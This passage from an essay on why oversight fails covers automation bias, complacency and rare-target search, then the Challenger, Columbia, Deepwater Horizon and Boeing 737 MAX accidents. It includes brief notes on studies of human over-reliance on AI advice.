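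Extra information can make people more confident in a mistaken judgement without making them more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real patient's history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and estimated how many they had got right. Random guessing would have got 20% right. The judges' accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Oskamp studied only one patient and a small group of judges, so his percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie later found the same pattern when they gave fans of American football more and more facts about games and asked them to predict the outcomes.

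The experiment resembles the four approvals in the previous section, except that all the false confidence comes from one person. With each instalment the judges felt they knew the patient better, and they did not ask whether it helped them answer the questions. The falling level reading and the silent second alarm at Texas City had much the same effect on the board operator. Both seemed to confirm that the tower was not overfull, but the operator had no valid confirmation of that.

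### When people stop looking

People sometimes stop checking instruments because a machine is doing it for them. Psychologists have studied this failure more closely than fixation, in which people look at a reading and misunderstand it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 volunteers do two tasks by hand on a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were also supposed to notice when the system failed. Those whose system kept a constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about 82%. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. The researchers used the term automation-induced complacency for the first result, in which people busy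 with other tasks shifted their attention away from a system that behaved consistently.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) put 80 students through simulated flights, giving half of them an aid that announced events needing a response. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that the ordinary gauges showed clearly. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them that the gauges were reliable. Researchers call both errors automation bias. They classify missing an event because no alarm sounded as an error of omission, and following a wrong recommendation as an error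 of commission.

The omission result is more troubling for an overseer. An alarm adds a chance of detection only if people keep checking as they did before. If they check less, the alarm partly replaces their own inspection, and they are more likely to miss faults it can't detect than if they had no alarm.

Rarity has a similar effect on people searching by eye. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When one image in ten did, they missed 16%, and when one in a hundred did, they missed 30%. The images were no harder, but when tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always no and gave it more readily.

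An inspector's detection rate depends on working conditions, including how rare faults are, and this undermines a common way of estimating how good an inspection is. If trainers measure an inspector's detection rate on a test set in which half the items are faulty, and she then works where only one item in a thousand is faulty, the measured rate will probably be too high.

### Are these really errors?

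Neville Moray, a British psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, thought that operators were too readily called complacent. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki explained why in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once, so the best policy is to look less often at the ones that seldom fail. If a gauge should be checked every ten minutes, an operator who does exactly that will still miss four out of five faults that last two minutes. To show complacency, an experimenter therefore needs more than a missed fault. He has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often than that.

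The objection is sound, and it weakens the 1993 result, which counted missed failures without setting such a standard. Volunteers who had only one task did well, which also fits Moray's account, since they had no reason to ration their attention. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) did set such a standard in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They gave 24 participants a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed its faults, then compared the readings each participant consulted before accepting a diagnosis with the readings needed to verify it. Participants checked too little by that standard. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not always enough.

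Even where Moray is right about the operator, his argument offers little reassurance to whoever designs the oversight, because the best rate of checking depends on how often the instrument is believed to fail, and that belief is part of the system model. An operator who checks at the best rate for an instrument that fails once a decade will check far too rarely if it fails once a month. The argument also doesn't excuse what happened at Three Mile Island, where the crew looked at the pressurizer level constantly but misunderstood what it meant.

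Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) challenged the rare-target result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row press the key too soon, sometimes just as they notice the target. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses at low target rates disappeared. On this view, the misses are errors of response rather than perception, and an undo button would fix them. Wolfe's group replied with harder images resembling airport baggage scans and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct their answers.

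A study in a working clinic supports the reply to Fleck and Mitroff. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Fleck and Mitroff were probably right about simple displays and quick responses, but their account doesn't explain why radiologists, who take their time over difficult images, also miss more cancers when cancer is rare.

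The results from radiologists also answer part of another complaint, that so much of this research relies on students who have nothing at stake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is somewhat at odds with the 2008 experiment, in which training did help. Most likely, letting people see the system fail helps somewhat, but telling them to be careful does little. The direction of the effect in student experiments is more reliable than the exact percentages, because experimenters have to make failures far more frequent than they are in a real plant to observe any.

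More recent studies test AI models instead of cockpit aids. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, even though they were qualified, had been taught about AI's mistakes and were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and used written cases, so it is weak evidence of how many patients such errors would harm.

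For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on people's own accounts and can't show whether the confidence or the habit came first. Users may treat fluent writing as a sign that the content is correct, which would explain the result, but an AI model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one.

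### From operators to institutions

Unlike operators on a night shift, an institution can take months over a decision, compare records from many plants and pay someone to test a gauge against a known level. Experiments on individuals who have seconds or minutes to decide therefore can't establish that institutions make the same mistakes, or make them for the same reasons. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports automation bias in teams, so adding a second person won't necessarily prevent it, but a team at a simulator works under very different conditions from a regulator.

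The accident reports offer more direct evidence, because both describe managers or regulators relying on proxies. The CSB found that BP managers treated the low personal injury rate at Texas City as an indicator of safety, although it did not give a true picture of the danger of fires and explosions. A refinery can have few falls and hand injuries while its towers and vents deteriorate. In the nuclear industry, the President's Commission found that people equated satisfying the regulations with being safe. It also found that after years of operation with no evidence of harm to the public, a belief that the plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction. An operator comes to trust an instrument in much the same way after a long run of normal readings. AI developers who rely on evaluations face a similar problem, since a test score is also a proxy.

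Institutions can also fail when people within them already know about a problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They did no serious damage because the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority independently identified the problem. According to the President's Commission, no one passed the lesson on to the utilities before the Three Mile Island accident.

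Two crews at two plants misread the same pattern in the same way, so it is hard to blame the second crew's mistake on personal failings. A psychological explanation is also limited, because experiments on attention don't explain why three engineers' correction to the system model never reached the people reading the gauge.

The psychology fits the board operator's superiors at Texas City even less well than it fits the operator, who trusted a reading that looked normal. Workers had reported the faulty transmitter before the startup, but supervisors put off the repair because they thought there was too little time, and they started the unit anyway. Nobody carried out the formal safety review that BP required before a restart. A supervisor stopped the technicians' alarm checks and then initialled the form to say they were complete.

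## How do careful reviews explain warning signs away?

Unlike the managers at Texas City, who skipped a safety review that BP's rules required, NASA reviewed every space shuttle launch. Engineers and managers met beforehand for a Flight Readiness Review, where they went over problems from earlier flights and decided whether it was safe to fly. In 1986 and 2003, NASA launched a shuttle with a fault that people in the programme had been recording and discussing for years. Both times the fault destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven.

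### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. On some flights, hot gas damaged the rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty as extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

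In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as normal. The first damaged ring is a surprise, so engineers analyse it and conclude that the joint can tolerate that much damage. A review accepts their conclusion. People then compare the next damaged ring with the last one instead of with the undamaged ring the designers had expected, and it no longer looks alarming. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's view that "engineers and managers together" arrived at a definition of the situation that let them carry on. The engineers who later objected to the launch belonged to the group that had accepted the damage.

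The day before Challenger's last launch, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F by morning. He told Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy* that he was "really worried" about how the O-ring seals would work in such cold. The forecast for launch time was 31°F. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had damaged more O-rings than any other.

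Thiokol and two NASA centres discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference that night. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley described it in a 1989 paper, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. For the flights with damaged O-rings, the participants had a plot of the number of damaged rings against joint temperature. The points formed a rough U, with the most damage on the coldest flight and the next most on the warmest, so the group concluded that the flight record gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some participants, including the engineer Roger Boisjoly, still believed on physical grounds that cold was dangerous, and some wanted to wait until it was warmer than 53°F. Thiokol finally faxed NASA a recommendation to launch on schedule. In the same fax, it called the temperature data "not conclusive" but also stated that colder rings would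 be harder and so take longer to seat, which could cause a leak.

The plot left out every flight with no damage, because the people who made it thought those flights were irrelevant to the effect of temperature. But to tell whether cold causes damage, they also needed to know how often warm flights escape it. The full record covers 23 launches. All four launches below 65°F damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cut-off comes from looking at the data. Cherry wonders whether people would have read even the incomplete plot correctly if the warmest flight on it had damaged one ring instead of two.

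Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. These figures need caution because the 31°F estimate extends a trend 22 degrees below any previous launch, and because the statisticians worked after the accident, when everyone knew which variable mattered. Even so, they needed only data that existed on the night of the teleconference. NASA did not usually ask for such estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) says the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything."

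People still disagree about whether the managers acted in good faith. According to a summary of Vaughan's book, the presidential commission and the press settled on the account that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake but involved no misconduct. In her view, the managers followed NASA's rules, and the engineers' worry about cold did not meet the standard of evidence in those rules. Much supports her case. Engineers had helped to accept the damage over several years, and their own plot seemed to show no trend. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have had a strong reason to wait if he had believed the engineers, because losing a shuttle would delay the programme far more than waiting for a warmer morning.

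But the standard of evidence favoured launching, because people who wanted to wait had to prove that 31°F was dangerous and nobody had to prove that it was safe. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the flight record could not settle the question. NASA had accepted the O-ring damage because earlier flights had survived it, and managers could have used the same reasoning to postpone a launch much colder than any of those flights. Vaughan is probably right about what they believed, but sincere belief does not explain why they counted doubt in favour of launching. Pressure to keep to the schedule could explain it, even if nobody consciously decided to risk the crew.

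### Columbia

The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold fuel, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the original specification prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle, and required the shuttle's heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. Foam kept falling on later flights, and pictures show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had imagery.

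Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-carved wedge where struts joined the tank to the orbiter, which carried the crew. NASA normally listed such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch.

| Date of flight | What came off | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without recording any correction of the cause |
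| January 1990 | Patches of foam up to 28 inches across, the largest reaching into the ramp | Blamed trapped gas, made vent holes in the foam and closed the anomaly |
| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, and another said it was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 and March 1994 | Smaller pieces | Did not notice the losses until after the Columbia accident |
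| October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Did not list an anomaly, and asked for a report on the cause that came due after two more flights |

NASA's formal definitions of both labels required people to know and understand the threat. A problem was an "accepted risk" if they also could not completely eliminate the threat and thought it unlikely to recur, and "no safety-of-flight issue" if the threat was harmless. But NASA had not established why the foam came off, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the continuing uncertainty on a lack of thorough hazard analysis. The Board also found that NASA had a process for redoing a hazard analysis when engineers changed a design or replaced a part, but not when something unexpected happened in flight. Reviewers could close one anomaly after another without anyone having to reconsider the premise that foam could not seriously damage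 the orbiter.

NASA's photo analysts recommended listing the October 2002 foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, but programme managers declined, a decision the Board considered pivotal. At the readiness review for the next flight, on October 31, a manager presented slides that described the tank as safe to fly "with no new concerns (and no added risk)". The slides included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. Other points, such as the foam workers' long experience, were true but gave no reason to expect less foam to fall.

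NASA's headquarters safety office also presented an estimate that the ramps had a 99% probability of keeping their foam. The estimate covered 61 flights, leaving out three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It combined left and right ramps, although a right ramp had never been seen to fail, and counted flights without pictures as having no losses. (One known loss among the 122 ramps on 61 flights gives about 99%.) The Board later found seven losses, including the one on Columbia's last flight, among the 72 missions with usable pictures of the left ramp, a rate of about 10%. Two of those losses came to light only after the accident, but NASA could have seen that its estimate was wrong without them. Dividing the four losses it already knew about by the 71 earlier missions with usable pictures would have given a rate of nearly 6%, several times the roughly 1% implied by the estimate.

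During the review, NASA's head of safety questioned the reasoning, and the participants agreed to change the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". They then signed the certificate to fly. The new label was more candid, but nobody changed the tank, updated the ten-year-old hazard report or tested what a large piece of foam would do to the orbiter.

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and a piece of ramp foam hit its left wing. Photo analysts at the Marshall Space Flight Center noticed the strike on film at 9:30 the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Rae and Alexander, drawing on the Board's report, write that programme managers had shared their belief that the strike was harmless before any analysis began. A Debris Assessment Team then estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Its developers had validated it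 for a limited set of impacts, and this strike was far outside that set. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this strike.

Crater predicted a dangerous amount of damage. The team believed that the program tended to exaggerate, so they used their judgement to reduce the estimate to an acceptable level. This would have been reasonable for an impact like those in Crater's validation tests, but this piece of foam was much larger. Nobody knew whether Crater exaggerated at that size, so the sensible conclusion would have been that the damage was unknown. The team were uneasy and asked for pictures of the wing from outside sources, but nobody passed the request on. The Board concluded, in findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage.

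The team's doubts got less attention as its result moved up to the mission's managers. At a management meeting on January 24, participants heard that there was no safety-of-flight issue and spent little time on the assumptions behind that conclusion. Engineers who attended thought the managers had focused on the answer and paid little attention to the large uncertainties. As with the cold in 1986, managers also expected engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, and the pictures might have supplied that proof.

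The schedule may also have mattered. NASA wanted to deliver a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on time, and delaying the flight after the October 2002 foam loss would have put that date at risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this appeared to have influenced managers, and it called the 99% estimate a "sleight-of-hand effort". But Rae and Alexander report that during Columbia's flight its managers worried about how the strike would affect the safety rationale for later missions. That worry makes sense only if they expected Columbia to land, so it is good evidence that they sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. Their failure to get pictures is harder to interpret, since the Board found that managers also assumed nothing could have been done about a damaged wing. Most likely, they believed the shuttle was safe and the schedule discouraged them from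 testing that belief. Spaceflight Now reported that the Board insisted individuals were still responsible for their decisions, even when the context explained them.

### What people learn from lucky escapes

The shuttle programme had come close to disaster before. In December 1988, debris from a booster hit Atlantis during launch. The crew inspected the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, said later that the orbiter looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. After landing, engineers counted 707 dents and found one tile missing. By chance, that tile had covered a thick aluminium plate. Gibson told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. The programme closed the matter because a better material was about to replace the one that had broken off the booster.

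Researchers call such an event a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term to good outcomes that depend on chance, which excludes disasters that people avert by heroic action at the last minute. Organisations ought to learn from near misses, since each one shows, with little or no loss, how a disaster could happen. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that people tend to count them as successes instead.

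In one experiment, students and people who worked for NASA, as employees or contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the group. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. But the same decision can lead to a near miss or a failure depending only on luck, so participants were rewarding the manager for being lucky.

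In the second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested what people would do next. In one, everyone got the same failure data, but only one group got a final paragraph about near misses. People who read it tended to choose a riskier option, because the risk felt smaller to them.

Surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is mild, so this response could be partly rational, but surviving it only a few times is weak evidence. NASA knew of four losses of ramp foam before Columbia's last flight, and every orbiter had landed safely. If each loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been a 41% chance of four safe landings (0.8⁴). Four safe landings could therefore hardly justify calling foam a maintenance problem.

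Tinsley and colleagues later found in experiments that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more willing to take precautions. Gibson clearly saw the 1988 flight in the second way, but the reviewers who closed the matter seem to have seen it in the first.

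These studies used short written scenarios and individual decisions, so they can't show how much luck contributed to either shuttle accident. Besides seeing lucky landings, NASA's engineers had made repairs, drilled holes and put in putty, and a safe flight after a repair looks like evidence that the repair worked. Luck is probably harder to recognise in an organisation that fixes things between flights than it was in the experiments.

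### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were preparing to seal a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. To check it, the crew ran a negative pressure test, in which they reduced the pressure in the drill pipe to zero and watched for flow or a rise in pressure, either of which would mean something was getting into the well.

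In Rae and Alexander's account, the crew could not bring the pressure all the way down on the first attempt, and it then rose. On the second and third attempts they got it down, but it rose again. Someone proposed a "bladder effect", in which fluid in the riser, the large pipe surrounding the drill pipe, was squeezing the drill pipe and raising the pressure inside it. If that were true, the readings would not be evidence about the cement. The crew then ran the test on the kill line, one of several smaller pipes leading into the well. Its pressure stayed low, and they took this as a pass.

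Testing on the kill line was a legitimate procedure, and BP's latest drilling permit specified it. But it made sense only if the kill line and the drill pipe were at the same pressure, and the pressure in the drill pipe remained high throughout. That was a clear sign that the cement had failed, yet the crew read the test as a pass. Later that day oil and gas burst out of the well. The explosion killed 11 people and sank the rig.

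The last result should have done little to reassure the crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leaking well fails the test nine times in ten, a sound well fails it one time in twenty, and the results of repeated tests are independent. A leaking well would then produce three failures followed by a pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. A sound well would do so with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.01%. The full record, including the pass, therefore multiplies the odds of a leak by about 600. By setting the three failures aside, the crew relied on the pass alone, which is much weaker evidence and favors a sound well.

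Attributing the failed tests to the bladder effect meant denying that the tests were independent. If one cause was distorting every reading in the drill pipe, three failures were no stronger evidence than one, and perhaps no evidence at all. Appealing to a shared error in this way is a valid kind of argument, but it needs its own evidence, and Rae and Alexander describe the bladder effect as previously unknown. The explanation also let everyone keep their existing picture of the well.

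The crew had reason to expect a good result from the pressure test, since they thought of it as routine and other checks on the cement had seemed favourable. But the cement mixture had been unstable in three laboratory tests. People blamed the tests, and the laboratory finished a fourth only after the crew had pumped the cement. A team was on the rig, ready to examine the cement with instruments in a procedure called a cement bond log, but BP sent them back to shore because a general-purpose decision tree did not call for the procedure. The pressure test was then the only check left on the cement barrier.

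The people on the rig probably did not knowingly trade safety for time at this point, since they were standing above the well. Their case supports Vaughan's general view that people can misread a plain warning without intending to ignore it.

### How the warnings got lost

Rae and Alexander sort the failures in the four accidents they examined by the stage at which the warning disappeared. Their categories also fit Challenger, which was not one of the four.

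| Mechanism | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | An analysis looks correct but fails to identify the danger or its importance | The nail test on the 787 battery; the reviews that closed earlier foam losses |
| Anomaly wrongly attributed | People find a problem and blame the check, then repeat the check, change the analysis or relax the pass mark | The bladder effect; the unstable cement; the reduced Crater estimate |
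| Motivated scepticism | People demand more of bad news than of good news, then reject it, reinterpret it or prefer a second opinion | The demand for proof that the foam strike was dangerous; the teleconference before Challenger |
| Uncertainty lost in communication | The analysts have doubts, but decision-makers receive a simple answer | The Debris Assessment Team's result as managers heard it |

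Reviewers have the least evidence of a problem when a risk assessment leaves out the hazard altogether. Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer was meant to shut the well in an emergency, and its control system had a 472-page risk assessment. Investigators later concluded that the device failed because the drill pipe had buckled and become hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not consider.

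Doubt that gets lost on the way up is different, because somebody in the organisation already has the knowledge. The starkest example in Rae and Alexander's study is an Australian government programme that paid for home insulation in 2009. At a meeting that February, industry representatives told officials that people had died installing foil insulation in New Zealand. Officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, and the resulting list of risks left out both workplace safety and training. Four installers died within about a year of the meeting, two of them electrocuted when they fixed foil insulation with metal staples. The risk assessment had removed a danger from the officials' attention. (This was hardly sound procedure, since nobody had invited the electrical trades to the meeting.)

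A single episode can fall into several of these categories. Rae and Alexander put the early foam reviews under missed hazards, but they also quote the Columbia board's finding that shuttle engineers reinterpreted evidence of poor performance as acceptable, which is closer to motivated scepticism. They warn that people can recognise the mechanisms only in hindsight, and they offer their ideas about the causes as hypotheses. They chose four accidents and did not compare them with projects that went well. Engineers are often right to repeat tests and discount odd readings, and a study of disasters can't show how often.

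Some support for motivated scepticism comes from psychology rather than accident reports. Rae and Alexander cite Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), who found that people examine information less critically when it agrees with the conclusion they prefer. Nobody had tested this directly on safety information when Rae and Alexander wrote, but the shuttle record contains something close to a comparison. The 99% estimate went through a formal review despite omitting three known foam losses that a glance at the list of past flights would have revealed. Less than three months later, when Crater predicted serious damage, engineers found reasons to doubt it within days.

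## How was the Boeing 737 MAX certified on a false assumption about pilots?

Boeing certified the 737 MAX on the assumption that if a piece of software wrongly pushed the nose down, the pilots would notice and correct it within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered that software on two nearly new aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Both crews lost control, and all 346 people on board died.

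### What the software did

The MAX was a 1967 design updated with larger engines. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the new engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an aircraft stalls if it gets too large. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a set threshold.

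Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS would push again five seconds later. To prevent further pushes, the crew had to cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

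### How a severity grade decides what engineers check

Manufacturers list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide. A catastrophic failure, as with the 787's battery, must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A major failure can reduce the crew's control or add to their workload, so it must also be unlikely, but under less strict requirements.

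Boeing graded a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that this grade was too low to require a second sensor. The report also quotes FAA guidance that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. A grade of "catastrophic" would have made using one sensor very hard to justify.

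The grade depended on the pilots because a false activation was a nuisance if they reacted promptly but could destroy the aircraft if they didn't. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as catastrophic if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them. A false activation was graded major partly because Boeing decided that pilots would counter it in four seconds or less, a figure that followed accepted FAA standards.

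A calculation with an invented failure rate shows how much the design relied on the pilots. Suppose one crew in ten failed to respond to a false activation in time. False activations would then have to occur less than once in 100 million flight hours to keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours. That rate would be hard to achieve with a sensor mounted on the outside of the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit it. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. We can't calculate a failure rate from that count without the number of hours flown, but it shows that engineers had reason to plan for a bad reading. Boeing used two sensors in its version of MCAS for a military tanker.

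Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots assessed how serious the result was. They could see the trim wheel turning, feel the extra force on the control column and tell that the nose was dropping. But the NTSB found that the tests did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement. A false high reading from the sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told investigators that it had focused on the response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

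The test had much the same flaw as the nail test on the 787's battery. It left out conditions that made the failure dangerous, so it was unlikely to reveal the danger. A pilot who responds quickly to a moving stabiliser may respond much more slowly if he first has to work out whether the aircraft is stalling or his airspeed reading is wrong.

The low grade, which resulted from the assumption about pilots, also reduced scrutiny of that assumption, making it less likely that anyone would discover the mistake. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), notes that nobody singled out MCAS for extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so nobody designed tests for that purpose.

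### Evidence before the crashes

Boeing had evidence against the assumption by November 2012. In a simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's severity tests did not reproduce the other alerts, so he probably faced an easier problem than an airline crew would. A second pilot had reacted faster and, according to Aviation Week, said more analysis was needed.

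A professional test pilot took more than twice the assumed time to respond. One slow response doesn't show how often crews would be slow, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. Boeing instead recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or airline pilots.

In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS, originally designed for high-speed manoeuvres, to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser further. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing left the grade unchanged. But Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told House investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly,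 or that a test pilot had responded slowly to it in 2012.

Some engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. His colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

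That exception was a fair description of what later happened. Boeing told the House committee that its technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor causing repeated activation, but had decided against a redesign because a crew could manage the problem with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". Boeing's engineers had therefore identified the hazard but dismissed it because they trusted the assumption about pilots.

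### What the crews did

Three flights are known to have tested the premise under real conditions, including one the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault. The table compares four of Boeing's assumptions with what the NTSB, the House committee and Aviation Week report about those flights.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | All three crews had a shaking control column and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. None immediately carried out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
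| Pilots immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the column | The Lion Air crew that crashed countered more than 20 activations, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first |
| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew tried to move the stabiliser by hand, but air loads made the wheel hard to turn |
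| Trained crews follow the memorised procedure | On the earlier Lion Air flight, a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but later restored power |

Boeing used the same assumptions about how pilots would react for flight controls on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that neither crew in the fatal accidents had reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would.

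Lion Air's failings don't explain why crews at two airlines struggled with the same failure, though some people blame the airlines for the crashes. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Lion Air did have a poor safety record. The day before its crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings, and investigators rejected photographs meant to document the repair because they showed a different aircraft. The captain of the flight before the crash did not report that his crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked a valuable clue. Better maintenance and reporting might well have prevented the first accident, but an aircraft has to tolerate some bad sensors and imperfect crews.

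### The FAA's decision after the first crash

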